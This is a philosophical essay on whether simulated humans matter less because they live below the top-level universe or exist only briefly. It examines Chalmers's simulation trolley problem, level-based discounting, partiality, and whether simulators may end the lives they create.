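# Whether simulated humans matter less because they live outside the top-level universe or are simulated only briefly

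## The question and the terms it needs

Simulated humans are people whose minds, as well as their surroundings, are produced by a computer simulation. Nobody yet knows how to make one. Philosophers still argue about what we would owe them, and much of that argument is about whether they would be conscious, and so whether there would be anyone to harm. If they would be conscious, a narrower question is whether they could still matter less than other humans, either because their universe runs on somebody else's computer or because many of them would exist only briefly.

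The question comes from chapter 18 of David Chalmers's *Reality+* (2022), a book about the philosophy of virtual worlds. A trolley problem is a choice about whom a runaway trolley should hit when it must hit someone. In what Chalmers calls the simulation trolley problem, the choice is between five simulated humans and one ordinary human. He concludes that one may not kill the five to save the one.

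### From consciousness to equal status

The argument for that answer is short:

1. Consciousness is what gives a being moral status.
2. A perfect simulation of a human brain has the same sort of consciousness as the brain.
3. So simulated humans have the same moral status as ordinary humans.

A being has moral status, in this sense, when we have to take its welfare into account for its own sake. For step 1, Chalmers relies partly on people's intuitions. Most people he has asked would rather run over five "zombies" (near-duplicates of humans with no inner life) than one conscious human.

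Step 2 appeals to many philosophers because they think a mind depends on the pattern of causes and effects in a brain, whatever the brain is made of. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, argues that if neurons were replaced in a way that preserved this pattern, people probably wouldn't report that their experiences were fading. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, instead bets that experience depends on physical details of living brains, such as large-scale electrical oscillations, which a computer could represent without having. We can suppose that Chalmers is right, because otherwise simulated humans would matter less (or not at all) for lack of consciousness, whatever their location or lifespan.

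The argument first runs into trouble at step 3. The zombie case suggests that a being needs consciousness to matter, or at least that consciousness is very important. But it follows that simulated humans have the same status as ordinary ones only if consciousness is all that matters, and Chalmers includes that condition in the step. He allows that status might come in degrees and suggests that ants may have very little of it. In that case, though, the degree of status depends on the degree of consciousness, and a simulated human is as conscious as anyone else. Ranking simulated humans lower requires some other factor that affects the status of equally conscious beings.

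Chalmers considers two reasons why simulated humans might matter less. Nonsimulated humans may have higher moral status "simply because they're in the top-level universe", or brief simulations may count for less simply because they don't last as long. This report calls these the location exception and the brevity exception. He finds both "somewhat implausible", and adds that their drawbacks show up once we imagine that we are the simulated ones. He spends only a few sentences on the exceptions and his reply, so much of the case on either side has to come from other work, most of it about death, killing and the duties of creators rather than about computers.

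Chalmers's later view, if accepted, would close the gap in step 3. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, he admits that his book wavered between saying that consciousness is necessary for moral status and saying that it is both necessary and sufficient. He distinguishes partial moral status (mattering for one's own sake to any extent) from full moral status (mattering as much as ordinary humans do, and in the same way). He then suggests that any subjective experience is enough for partial status and conscious thought is enough for full status. Simulated humans think consciously, so on this view they have full status wherever they are and however long they last, and both exceptions fail. But he calls the view only "somewhat attractive" and says that neither half is obvious. Anyone drawn to one of the exceptions will deny that conscious thought is enough, so citing the view against them would assume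 what is in dispute.

Other critics, including Vaidya (2023) in *A Critical Notice on the Moral Grounding Question in David Chalmers' Reality+*, question whether a being needs conscious experience to have moral standing. If they are right, some beings without such experience may matter too, but this would not lower the standing of simulated humans who have it.

Chalmers also asks in the chapter when it is permissible to create or end a simulation, and what its creators are responsible for. He sees few problems with simulations without life, such as the simulations of galactic history that cosmologists already run without needing an ethics board's permission. Simulating the evolution of plants would not change much, but simulating minds would. He considers an intelligence agency that simulates people under torture to study their reactions. If those people are conscious and suffer, he says,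 the project is horrific, and if they are not, it is perhaps acceptable. He was more direct about ending simulated lives in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), where he said that one should not indiscriminately kill conscious simulated beings just because it is convenient, or indiscriminately create them and turn them off. The word "indiscriminately" leaves open what a good enough reason would be.

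### Who is simulated, and where

A person can spend a whole life in a virtual world without being a simulated human. In *The Matrix*, Neo's body lies in a pod while a computer feeds his brain the sights and sounds of a city. In Nautilus' *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, an excerpt from the book, Chalmers calls someone like Neo a "biosim", a biological being outside the simulation and connected to it. Simulated humans are "pure sims", which have simulated brains and live wholly inside the simulation, as most of the characters do in Daniel Galouye's 1964 novel *Simulacron-3*. The difference bears on both exceptions. Neo's brain is in the same universe as the pod, so for moral purposes he presumably lives in that universe, whatever he sees around him. If someone switched off the simulation, Neo would lose the city but stay alive, whereas a pure sim would have no body outside it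 to wake up in.

The top-level universe, or base reality, is the universe that is not simulated. A universe's level is how many simulations deep it is. Base reality is level 0. A simulation on a computer in base reality is level 1, and if its inhabitants build computers and simulate people, those people live at level 2. Chalmers often speaks of simulators in "the next universe up", so going up means moving to a lower-numbered level.

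A universe's level depends only on which universes are simulated inside which others. We can't infer a universe's size, age, or pleasantness from its level, and its inhabitants may be unable to find out which level they are on. Chalmers thinks no one can prove they are not in a simulation, because any evidence they offered could itself be simulated. Godfrey-Smith, who does not take the possibility seriously, reports that Chalmers puts the probability of such scenarios at about 25%.

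The location exception therefore applies only if the "ordinary human" in the trolley problem, who lives one level above the five simulated humans, lives at level 0, the top level. If our universe is at level 1, a human here and a human in one of our simulations both live outside the top level, so the exception as Chalmers words it gives neither an advantage over the other. Ranking them would require a different principle, such as that moral status drops a little with every level.

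A simulation can be brief in simulator time, which is the length of the run by the simulator's clock, or in experienced time, which is how long it lasts for the people inside. The introduction to *Reality+* imagines a dating app that simulates many futures for a couple to see whether they are compatible. Such an app would have no obvious use for a run once it had its answer, so the run might be short in simulator time. Experienced time can be enormously different. In an episode of the cartoon *Rick and Morty* that Chalmers retells, Morty puts on a helmet, lives out 55 years as a man called Roy, and emerges a moment later. Morty is not a pure sim, but a simulated couple could likewise have fifty years of marriage between two taps on a phone. It is hard to see why it should matter to them that their simulation was brief by the phone's clock.

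### What "counts for less" could mean

Chalmers states the location exception in terms of moral status. He describes the brevity exception more loosely, saying that brief simulations might "count for less". This phrase could mean at least four things.

The claim that simulated humans matter less could be a claim about their moral status. A dog has some moral status but a cup has none, so if I smash your cup, I may wrong you but not the cup.

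The claim that simulated humans matter less could be about welfare, which is how well a being's life goes for that being. Someone in constant pain has low welfare but full moral status, and the pain gives other people more reason to help. Chalmers separates welfare from moral status by imagining a being he calls a philosophical Vulcan, which is conscious and has thoughts and goals but never feels pleasure, pain or anything else good or bad. He is glad not to be a Vulcan, because feeling makes his life better. But he thinks a Vulcan matters about as much as a human, and that killing one to save an hour on the way to work would be monstrous.

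The harm of death is what a being loses by dying, which on most accounts is the good life it would otherwise have had. A woman who dies at 25 may lose sixty years while a man who dies at 95 may lose two, so death usually harms her more than it harms him. Few people would conclude that his moral standing was lower than hers.

The wrongness of killing is different again, because it concerns an act and the person who does it. In a familiar case, a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save four others. Each of the four may lose as much by dying as the healthy patient would. Most people still think the surgeon must not kill the healthy patient. So the wrongness of a killing cannot depend only on how much harm it does or prevents. It may also depend on rights, consent, or what the killer has already done to the victim.

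Suppose someone says that a simulated human who will exist for only ten minutes of experienced time counts for less. On the status reading, a burn on his hand matters less than the same burn on anyone else's. On the welfare reading, his life contains less good than most because ten minutes leave little room for friendships or projects. On the harm-of-death reading, deleting him after nine minutes deprives him of only one minute. On the wrongness-of-killing reading, deleting him is less wrong than an ordinary murder, perhaps because he loses so little or for some other reason. Only the status reading contradicts Chalmers's conclusion that simulated humans have the same moral status as other humans, and only that reading would make it less serious to torture him for his ten minutes. The other three are compatible with giving his pain the same weight as anyone else's.

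Living at level 1 might lower a person's status directly, as the exception asserts, or it might instead lower their welfare, if a simulated life were a poorer one. Chalmers argues in *Précis of Reality+* that it need not be, because life in a sufficiently rich virtual world is roughly as valuable as life on a newly terraformed planet, which is roughly as valuable as ordinary life. If that is right, and the lives are equally long, location should not change the harm of death either. It could still affect the wrongness of killing, for example if simulators had some special claim over the lives they had made.

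The trolley problem is a poor instrument for telling these readings apart, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose, crudely, that one decides by adding up the good years each side would lose. Let *w* be the weight of a simulated human's interests compared with an ordinary human's, *s* the years that each of the five would lose, and *n* the years that the one would lose. Killing the five is the worse option whenever

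5 × *w* × *s* > *n*.

If everyone has the same number of years ahead, the five outweigh the one as long as *w* is greater than 1/5. So even if the location exception were true and simulated humans had half the status of ordinary ones, Chalmers's answer to the trolley problem would still be correct. Now suppose everyone has equal status, with *w* at 1, but the ordinary human has 40 years left and the simulation will end in five. Killing the five would take 25 years of life in total, while killing the one would take 40. The sum then favours killing the five, even though their status is equal.

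Many philosophers would reject this calculation because they think one may not kill five people to save one, however few years the five have left. But Chalmers seems to accept that the future can matter in a choice between equals. He writes that if we had to kill either one human or one Vulcan, the prospect of joy or suffering in the human's future could perhaps decide the choice, even though the two matter about equally. If the quality of the years ahead can decide it, it is hard to see why their number could not.

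## Whether the level a person lives on can matter in itself

Most simulated humans would differ from their simulators in several ways besides living below the top level. Somebody would have made them, a computer would produce their thoughts, and they probably could not affect anything outside their own world. Someone who thinks they matter less could have any of these differences in mind rather than the level itself.

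A person can be deliberately created, have a computed mind, or be cut off from us without living on a different level. A child whose parents used IVF exists because of other people's deliberate decisions, and she lives on the same level as they do. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Chalmers says that if he ever uploaded himself, he would replace his neurons with digital circuits one at a time, or perhaps ten at a time. A patient who did this could leave the hospital with a computed mind and still live on the same level as before. People in a galaxy too far away for any signal to reach us would live on our level, yet they would be more cut off from us than simulated people whom we could watch on a screen.

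To see whether level matters in itself, we can compare two people who differ only in level. Joan is a dentist in a sealed settlement on a remote planet in the top-level universe. Jean is a dentist in the same kind of settlement, simulated at level 1. The same company made both of them, computers produce both their minds, and nobody in either settlement can send a message out. They have the same memories and the same toothache. If we could get a painkiller to only one of them, would Joan have the better claim to it?

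It is hard to see why Jean would matter less than Joan, or even what separates them. Jean's computer is in the top-level universe, so in one sense she is there too. Neo counts as living outside the Matrix because his brain is outside it, and a defender of the location exception has to explain why the same rule doesn't put Jean on the top level with Joan. The natural answer is that Neo's brain is separate from the program that generates his city, whereas Jean's mind is part of the program that generates her settlement. But an engineer could move the part that produces Jean's mind to a second computer and connect the two with a cable. Jean would notice nothing. She would now be in Neo's position, and if her level determined her status, the move would have raised it. One could insist that she still counts as simulated because a computer produces her mind, but a computer also produces Joan's.

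The same doubt arises if the people stay the same and only our beliefs about their universe change. Suppose the simulators reveal themselves and show us our source code, which Chalmers mentions as one way we might learn that we are simulated. Toothaches would still hurt, but anyone who accepts the location exception must say that everyone on Earth has always mattered less than we supposed. They can fairly add that this need not change how we treat one another, because if everyone's interests count for half, we will make the same choices between them. Even so, a nurse would have thought her patient's pain mattered twice as much as it did, though she made no mistake about the pain or the patient.

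### No relevant difference

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, put this kind of doubt into a short argument:

1. If one being deserves some degree of moral consideration and another does not deserve the same degree, some relevant difference between them must account for it.
2. Some possible AIs do not differ from humans in any relevant respect.
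3. So some possible AIs deserve moral consideration similar to that of humans.

They use "AIs" to mean beings with human-like reasoning and capacity for joy and suffering, and they note that step 2 could be strengthened to cover beings who live entirely in simulated worlds. For our purposes, step 2 becomes the claim that Jean and Joan do not differ in any relevant way.

They defend step 1 briefly, saying that denying it would make ethics implausibly arbitrary. It leads to what they call the Difference Test: anybody who ranks one kind of being above another should be able to name the difference that justifies the ranking, or expect people to suspect bias. A defender of the location exception can accept all of that, because she has named a difference. She may have no further reason to offer, as Chalmers's phrase "simply because" suggests, but that alone doesn't refute her, since every chain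 of reasons stops somewhere. If someone asks why pain matters, for example, we can't say much more than that it hurts.

So the dispute is about step 2, and whether level could plausibly matter without a further reason why it does. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. On their view, what a being is made of and how it works inside matter only through their effects on how it thinks, feels and relates to others. They point out that all the well-known modern secular theories of moral status fit this proposal. They also think that people who imagine the cases vividly come to agree with it, and they cite science fiction as evidence, including Greg Egan's novels about simulated people.

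Neither consideration is conclusive. Philosophers developed those theories when everyone they knew of lived on the same level, so they had no reason to include level or rule it out. Schwitzgebel and Garza also warn that moral intuition may fail us with very strange minds, much as everyday physical intuition fails with very small or very fast things. Still, the traits these theories are based on, such as rationality or the capacity for pain, give whoever has them a stake in how we treat her, and the level she lives on does not. Joan cares about her tooth, her patients and whether she will live until spring. Being in an unsimulated universe gives her nothing more to care about, unless she cares about that too, in which case Jean, who thinks as she does, cares about it just as much.

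The level a person lives on could still matter under the proposal. Social properties, as they define them, include relationships that neither party knows about, such as parenthood, and living in a world that somebody else runs might be such a relationship. But they think this relationship would increase what the simulator owes, since whoever makes and controls a conscious being takes on duties beyond those owed to a stranger.

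### Distance, date and level

Philosophers have argued for much longer about whether two other kinds of location matter morally. In 1972 Peter Singer wrote that it makes no moral difference whether the person he helps is a neighbour's child ten yards away or a Bengali ten thousand miles away. He repeated the claim in *Outsiders* (Singer 2004), adding that, as far as he knew, nobody had disputed that distance in itself is morally irrelevant. His critics object that we owe more to neighbours and compatriots, but that objection is about relationships rather than distance.

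Most moral philosophers think that when a person lives does not matter in itself. Lloyd (2021) disagrees in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, and his long list of opponents includes Henry Sidgwick and Derek Parfit. Simon Caney gives the standard reason in a passage quoted in Mogensen's *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*: the time at which someone lives does not make her more deserving or her needs more pressing, so it is the wrong kind of property to raise or lower her moral status. This argument applies equally well to the level on which she lives. Sidgwick also had a more general principle, quoted in *Science and Speciesism*, that from the point of view of the universe one individual's good is no more important than another's. It would be odd if this principle applied only to individuals in the same universe.

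Levels differ from distance in that they have a top (or so the location exception assumes) and dependence between them runs only one way, so if the simulators' universe ended, the simulated one would end with it. Distance has neither feature, but time does have one-way dependence. Later generations exist only because earlier ones did, and the earlier ones could have prevented them, but not the reverse. Nobody concludes that our great-grandchildren will have a lower status than ours. Simulated people also depend on their simulators from moment to moment, but a patient on a ventilator depends from moment to moment on a machine that other people can turn off, and her status is the same as theirs.

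Lloyd instead challenges the analogy by arguing that dates do matter. He imagines someone trapped for life in a bunker with two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, the other a town of 6,000 in seventy years, and she can stop only one. Many people he has asked say that she should save the 5,000. He explains this by which events each person can still influence. The woman now and the residents of the first town in five days' time can influence nearly all the same events. By the time the second missile flies, seventy years of those events will be in the past, so its victims won't be able to influence them. He suggests that sharing responsibility for so many events is a relationship, a little like friendship or citizenship, and that it strengthens the duty to save.

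This is probably the best available model for a principled discount by level. A simulator can influence both her own world and the one she runs, while the people inside can influence only theirs, so they share only part of her responsibility, as the residents of the later town do with the woman in the bunker. But the discount depends on influence rather than level. If the simulated people found a way to send messages out, they would share more of the simulator's responsibility but be just as deeply simulated as before. The duty Lloyd describes also adds to a general duty to save anyone, which he thinks never disappears. The residents of the later town miss out on the additional duty, but their moral status is unchanged.

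Survey answers suggest that many people think two deaths can be equally bad even though we have a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one. Lloyd discusses a 2003 study by Shane Frederick in which 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution in a hundred years would be as bad as one next year. Yet when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in a hundred years to match one that saved 100 lives this year, the median answer was 324. Frederick suspects, though, that asking such a question hints that later lives should count for less, so the answers may not be sincere.

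### Simulations inside simulations

Suppose that moral status does fall with level. The simplest rule would multiply a person's weight by some constant *d*, between 0 and 1, at every step down, so that a person at level *k* has weight

*w* = *d*^*k*.

If *d* is one half, someone at level 1 counts for half as much as someone at the top, and someone at level 30 counts for about a billionth. We would have to save one person in the top-level universe rather than a billion people at level 30. A *d* closer to 1 leads to the same result further down, at level 197 if *d* is 0.9. Lloyd favours discounting by date but rejects a constant rate for the same reason. At some distance in time, it would value one life today above a billion later ones, which he finds extremely implausible.

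The rule doesn't reliably favour the top level either. *Simulation, self-extinction, and philosophy in the service of human civilization* (White, 2015) sets out Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be simulated, and on that account simulated civilisations might create simulations of their own. Suppose every universe runs ten simulations, each with as many people as the universe running it. Level *k* then has 10^*k* times the population of the top level. If *d* is one half, the people at level *k* have a combined weight of 5^*k* times the top level's, or 125 times at level 3. The top level would have more combined weight than each level below it only if *d* were below one tenth, and a person one level down would then count for less than a tenth as much as her simulator.

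We could give the weights a floor, for example

*w* = 0.8 + 0.2 × *d*^*k*,

so that nobody ever counts for less than four fifths of a person at the top. Lloyd makes this kind of repair for dates. The general duty to save supplies the floor, and the relationship between the two people supplies whatever lies above it. But relationships depend on who is acting. If that is where the extra 0.2 comes from, people at level 3 have it for one another, and the top level has lost its privilege.

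The version of the exception in *Reality+* has only two grades, the top level and everywhere else, so it avoids the trouble with great depths. Its weakness is that we may never know which grade we are in. Let nonsimulated humans have status 1 and all simulated humans 1/2, and take Chalmers's figure of about 25% for the chance that we are simulated ourselves. If we are at the top, a woman in one of our simulations counts for half as much as one of us. If we are not, she counts for just as much. Her expected weight compared with ours is

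0.75 × 1/2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625.

If living in the top-level universe gave people a higher moral status, then the more evidence we found that we were simulated, the better we would have to treat a simulated person, even though we had learned nothing new about her. And if every universe were simulated by another, without end, there would be no top level and nobody would have the higher status.

### Membership and loyalty

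A defender of the exception can reply that these examples rest on a mistaken view of moral status. Perhaps moral status is a standing that people have among others because they live together, make demands on one another and answer for what they do, rather than a trait each person has independently of others. Joan and Jean may have identical minds, but Joan belongs to the same world as the other people at the top level and could one day join their common life, while Jean lives in a world that those people run.

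Schwitzgebel and Garza consider two views of this kind. The first, which they draw from Thomas Hobbes, is that we owe nothing to beings with whom we have no social contract. The second is that our obligations weaken as we move outward from family to fellow citizens to foreigners, and may disappear beyond our own species. They reply that we would not excuse someone for torturing an intelligent alien just because it was outside our group.

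That refutes any rule that gives outsiders no protection. A milder rule could give everyone some protection and members more. But Jean is a full member of her own community, and Joan is not a member of it. If membership confers status, each of them has the higher status in her own community, and the top level is not special. The rule would also wrongly let the simulators decide who belongs. They could open a channel to Jean's settlement and start a shared life with its people. If keeping the channel shut lowered those people's status, the simulators could reduce what they owed Jean by refusing to talk to her.

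In his lecture *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams defends favouring one's own group without claiming that outsiders have a lower status. He thinks human beings are more important to us, but that there is no cosmic point of view from which they are more or less important than other creatures. In his view, the fact that someone is human can therefore be a reason for acting, without a further reason based on intelligence or language. If we hear that people are in a burning building, we send help without first asking what they are capable of.

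To show what kind of reason this is, Williams imagines aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They decide that our prejudices must be removed, and perhaps that we must be too. Some humans side with them on principle, while others resist under a banner like "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters' appeal to loyalty to their species is a real ethical appeal, and he ends by asking which side we are on.

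Somebody might ask the same question in the simulation trolley case. But Williams's views fit poorly with the location exception. Anyone who says that people have higher status just because of the universe they are in is claiming for them the absolute importance that he calls a relic of an enchanted world. He even mocks the idea that our location could show our importance, remarking that our place in the galaxy seems "almost extravagantly non-committal".

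The loyalty he does defend would probably cover Jean. She thinks, jokes and worries as humans do, and if her settlement caught fire we would naturally say that there were people inside. If she is excluded because she isn't an animal of our species, which is what Williams means by a human being, then the reason is biological, and it excludes Joan too. He also relies on species loyalty being a concept we already use all the time, whereas nobody has ever felt loyal to a level. Grau, in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends him against several criticisms by Julian Savulescu, including that he ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Whatever we think of that dispute, humans have organised much of their ethics around their species and none of it around being unsimulated.

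Finally, Williams separates other animals from creatures who could answer back. He says that the only question about animals is how we should treat them, and that anyone who thought the same about intelligent visitors would have seriously underestimated the problem. Jean is like the visitors in this respect, since she could answer back if anyone let her.

### Favouring one's own world

It can still be permissible for people to favour their own. Mogensen explains how this differs from ranking people. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think other people have lower moral status than she does, because he doesn't think everyone has to value her wellbeing more than theirs. His reason is agent-relative: it depends on who is acting. A difference in moral status would give everybody the same reason. If Jean had a lower status than Joan, a dentist Jean's husband had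 never met, even he would have to admit that Jean's toothache mattered less than Joan's.

It seems hard to justify partiality to a whole world, because most of the people in it are strangers, and we seem to have no more of a tie to them than to strangers elsewhere. Mogensen responds to a similar problem about generations with an example. Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger called Zoya are drowning, and the two women can save two of the three, but only by working together. Neither woman individually has a reason to prefer the other's child to Zoya, but together they have most reason to save their own two children. In the same way, he suggests, everyone now alive may jointly have reasons to put the next generation first, because its members are our children. A government in the top-level universe, deciding whether to pay for its own hospitals or for better conditions in its simulations,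 could say that it acts for a group of this kind.

This seems to be the best argument for favouring one's own level, but it gives level itself no role, because the joint reason comes from individuals' ties. If some citizens had simulated spouses or children, the group would have reason to put them first too. The group would have no such reason to favour people in another galaxy of the top-level universe over Jean if those people had no connection to anyone here.

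Merely sharing a level would not be a significant tie either. In *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his former supervisor, McMahan argues that how far we may favour someone depends on how significant our relationship with them is. He thinks he has a much stronger reason to help his own child than a stranger but, as an individual, hardly any more reason to help a stranger from his own country than one from abroad. He counts belonging to the same species among the weaker ties, along with belonging to the same race. Williams would have disagreed about species. It is harder to see how anyone could consider sharing a universe more than a weak tie, since we share ours with everything we have ever heard of.

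Singer would ask whether an impartial observer could approve of a given form of partiality. He thinks partiality towards one's children passes. In some radical early Israeli kibbutzim, which tried to raise all children communally, mothers used to sneak into the nursery at night to kiss their own. Suppressing such feelings is very hard on people, and children do better with parents who have them. Racial partiality has had the same intuitive appeal to many people, but it has contributed to terrible crimes and done little good, and societies have managed to reduce it. Partiality towards people on a particular level looks more like racial partiality. We could give it up without suppressing feelings like a parent's, and keeping it would encourage people to neglect those over whom they had almost total power.

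The degree of favour also has to be reasonable. Mogensen calculates that discounting people's wellbeing by 1.5% a year would mean valuing a benefit to one of us above the same benefit to 1,710 people living 500 years from now. He suggests checking such figures by asking whether we would put one of our own ahead of that many strangers alive today, which he thinks would take excessive clan loyalty. Halving people's weight at each level fails the same check by level 11, because one of us would outweigh more than two thousand people there.

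### From rescuing to killing

Suppose the people of one world may favour one another a little. It matters a great deal whether this extends to killing, because in the simulation trolley problem somebody has to kill five people to save one. McMahan thinks relationships affect our reasons to help quite differently from our reasons not to kill. His reason to help his child is much stronger than his reason to help a stranger, but he finds it absurd to suppose that his reason not to kill someone would be substantially weaker if that person were a stranger and not his child. Parfit went further, writing that special relations make no moral difference at all when we inflict grave harms.

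Mogensen rejects Parfit's claim, and he seems right to. Many people think that you may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. If the one is your own child, your reasons against turning it are surely much stronger, and Frances Kamm, among others, thinks that turning it would be wrong. So relationships do affect the ethics of killing, but they do so by giving the child extra protection, and the parent who refuses to turn the trolley is refusing to kill.

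If the trolley were instead heading for your child and you could turn it onto five strangers, many people would forgive you for doing so, but few would say you had a right to. If even parenthood doesn't give us that right, living on the same level can't. But when a parent's child and five strangers are drowning, most of us think the parent may swim to the child first. Similarly, if we may favour our own world, that might let us pay to rescue its people first without letting us kill anyone for their sake.

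Lloyd expresses the point about friends in numbers. Let *n* be the smallest number of people whose rescue would make it permissible to sacrifice one stranger. Most people would set a higher number for a friend, but the stranger's number would stay at *n*. Anyone who thinks it is easier to justify killing simulated people has to show that their number is below *n*, and partiality towards others doesn't show that. Lloyd does report that some people set a lower number for strangers in the future. They would accept an act that killed one stranger in fifty years' time to save only *n* − 1 others at that date. He leaves open how far the duty not to harm weakens with time. If these people are right, someone might try to extend the idea to levels, but a few people's intuitions about such cases wouldn't be enough to establish it.

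### Whether a simulated life is worth less

Some people may be drawn to the location exception because they think life in a simulation is fake, so less is at stake in it. White says the philosophers Cogburn and Silcox call this worry "axiological skepticism", the concern that a simulated existence could have no genuine value. He adds that it may encourage people to feel that other people's suffering is inconsequential. Cogburn and Silcox don't share the worry. By White's account, they think someone could show real bravery and honesty in a virtual world and have a life worth living there.

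The worry comes largely from Robert Nozick's experience machine. Nozick asked whether you would plug into a machine that gave you the experience of any success you like while your body lay in a tank. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Chalmers recalls a survey of professional philosophers in which about 15% said they would enter and seventy-odd per cent said they wouldn't. The usual explanation is that we want to do things, not just feel as if we had done them.

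Chalmers replies that a virtual world need not be much like Nozick's machine. The machine runs a script, so your triumphs aren't your doing, and presumably you are the only conscious person there. Jean decides for herself which tooth to pull, sometimes pulls the wrong one, and has patients who feel it. She also didn't give up another life to live in her world, as Nozick's volunteers do to enter the machine. If someone opened an experience machine in her settlement, she could refuse to enter it for the same reasons as Joan.

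Let us grant anyway that her life has less value than it seems to. Chalmers accepts that this can happen to people. If a man cares deeply about monogamy and his wife secretly has affairs, his life is worse than he thinks, even if he dies happy. Chalmers also says that if a script had guaranteed the success of his books, much of the meaning he had found in them would have been hollow. But nobody thinks that the deceived husband has a lower moral status, or that hurting him would be less serious. Most of us feel that his wife has already treated him badly.

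White worries about a slide from the claim that simulated lives lack value to the claim that simulated suffering doesn't matter, but that inference fails for a similar reason. Achievement and knowledge may require the right connection with reality, which a simulation would perhaps break, but a pain such as a toothache doesn't require it. If axiological scepticism were correct, simulated lives would lack some of the good in other lives but still contain all the pain. That might be a reason not to create such lives, but hardly a reason to care less about the people living them.

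Schwitzgebel has a different complaint about simulated life in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*. He points out that if we are simulated, the existence of the people and things we care about depends on contingencies that we can't control and can hardly assess. He would prefer reality to rest on something like a large, stable rock. This dependence may well make a simulated life worse, but we would normally be more concerned about someone, not less, if we learned that a stranger could end her life by flipping a switch.

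Death could still be less harmful to someone whose life is less valuable. Whether this is true of Jean depends on the years she has left. Some people in simulations might have wonderful decades ahead, unlike some people in the top-level universe, who certainly have miserable ones.

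## Whether simulators may end the lives they created

Jean, the simulated dentist, owes her existence to the company that runs her settlement. Anyone who thinks that killing her would be less serious than killing most people may have this debt in mind rather than her level. The argument would go like this:

1. The simulator gave Jean her life.
2. The simulator was free not to give it.
3. Whoever gives something she was free to withhold may later take it back.
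4. So the simulator may end Jean's life.

The argument, if it works, has little to do with where someone lives. The same company made Joan, who lives in the top-level universe, so the argument would allow it to kill her too. A stranger who came across Jean's computer would gain no right to switch it off, because he didn't create her. In the simulation trolley problem, the argument applies only to someone who made the five simulated humans or has their maker's permission. It also doesn't show that Jean matters less, since she could matter as much as anyone else even if her maker were entitled to kill her.

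Step 3 is the one that needs defending. People have been defending something like it for centuries, mostly on God's behalf.

### God's workmanship

When Job hears that his children are dead, he says that the Lord gave and the Lord has taken away. In the seventeenth century the royalist Robert Filmer claimed a similar power for fathers. He thought that begetting children gave a father absolute power over them, including the power of life and death, and he traced the authority of kings to this power. Locke complains in *Two Treatises of Government* that Filmer gives no reason why begetting should have this effect, so he answers an argument he has heard from others, that fathers have power over their children's lives because they gave them life.

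His first answer is that people who give something do not always have a right to take it back. He doesn't develop this, but a woman who gives her brother a kidney, for example, has no right to take it back if they quarrel.

Locke's second answer is that fathers don't really give life. To do that, a father would have to design the parts of a body, fit them together and put a living soul into them, but no father even knows how his child's eye works or can mend it when it fails. Locke adds that most fathers aren't thinking about making a child when they conceive one. He holds that only God makes people in the full sense, but concedes that anyone else who could do it "might indeed have some pretence [claim] to destroy his own workmanship".

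Locke could safely concede this when nobody could make a person, but a simulator might be able to. A programmer who wrote Jean's mind, knew what every part did and could repair it would meet Locke's conditions far better than any parent. A laboratory that scanned a brain and ran the copy would meet them much less well, since it could copy the brain without understanding it. If a cosmologist simulated a galaxy and people unexpectedly evolved there, she would have designed them no more than Locke thought fathers designed their children. Copying a human mind or letting one evolve seems likelier than writing one by hand, which nobody knows how to do.

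Locke also points out that if making children gave parents power over them, the mother would have at least an equal share. A simulated person might have hundreds of makers, including the people who designed the chips, wrote the software and had their brains scanned. If they all share the right to end Jean's life, it isn't clear that whoever controls the simulation may exercise it alone.

In the *Second Treatise on Government*, Locke bases God's right over our lives on his having made us. People are the work of "one omnipotent and infinitely wise Maker", so they are his property and are to last as long as he pleases, not as long as other people please. Locke uses this to explain why we may not kill one another. To apply it to a simulator, we would have to assume that making a person is enough to own her, whatever the maker is like. But Locke's God is also infinitely wise and everyone's rightful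 sovereign, and a simulator might be neither. Believers who trust God with their lives usually think that he knows what is good for them, never takes a life without sufficient reason and can give them a better one afterwards. A simulator could perhaps imitate the last of these by moving Jean to a pleasanter simulation. Ending her life in the settlement would then be justified because the move was good for her, but a simulator who merely wanted the computer back would not have that justification.

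The idea that makers own what they make also undermines most simulators' claims to own the people they simulate, because only a maker whom nobody had made would clearly own its creations. If God made the simulator, he owns her and presumably whatever she makes. If our universe is a simulation, the people who run it own us on the same principle, so a company here couldn't be sure that its simulated people were its own to destroy.

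Someone at the top level who doesn't believe in God might claim to be such a maker. She would still be claiming to own another person, and Schwitzgebel and Garza think that giving a humanlike AI a lower status because it is legally property would be about as odious as doing the same to a human slave. Even if she did own Jean, Locke says that nobody is free to destroy a creature in his possession unless some nobler use than its mere preservation calls for it.

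### Existential debt

A simulator might give up any claim to own Jean and say only that she ought to be grateful for the years she has had. Schwitzgebel and Garza call this the Objection from Existential Debt. In their example, you build a robot with a humanlike mind for $1,000 and pay $10 a month to maintain it. After a couple of years, you decide you would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. The robot protests that it deserves to go on existing as much as you do. You call it an ingrate and tell it that it owes you its life and you owe it nothing.

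They compare this with a defence of eating humanely raised meat. A steer has a happy life on green hills, and the rancher would never have bred it if he hadn't planned to slaughter it. According to this defence, the steer has no complaint because its life as a whole is good for it. Schwitzgebel and Garza aren't sure how well this works for animals, but they reject it for beings like us because of a third case. Ana and Vijay have a son, who lives happily for eight years. On his ninth birthday they decide they would rather buy a boat than go on paying for him. They can't easily find anyone else to take him, so they kill him painlessly. They defend this by saying that he had eight good years, and that they would never have had him if they had thought they must support him until he was eighteen.

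Schwitzgebel and Garza say that whatever the boy owes his parents, it is not a "callable debt" they can collect by killing him. They think creating a conscious being who has a human range of thought and feeling and expects to go on living is about as serious and irrevocable a decision as having a child.

A simulator could object that parents take on a role that includes caring for their children, whereas she never agreed to do anything for Jean. But Ana and Vijay never agreed to care for their son either. They had always meant to support him only for as long as they liked, and this doesn't make killing him any better.

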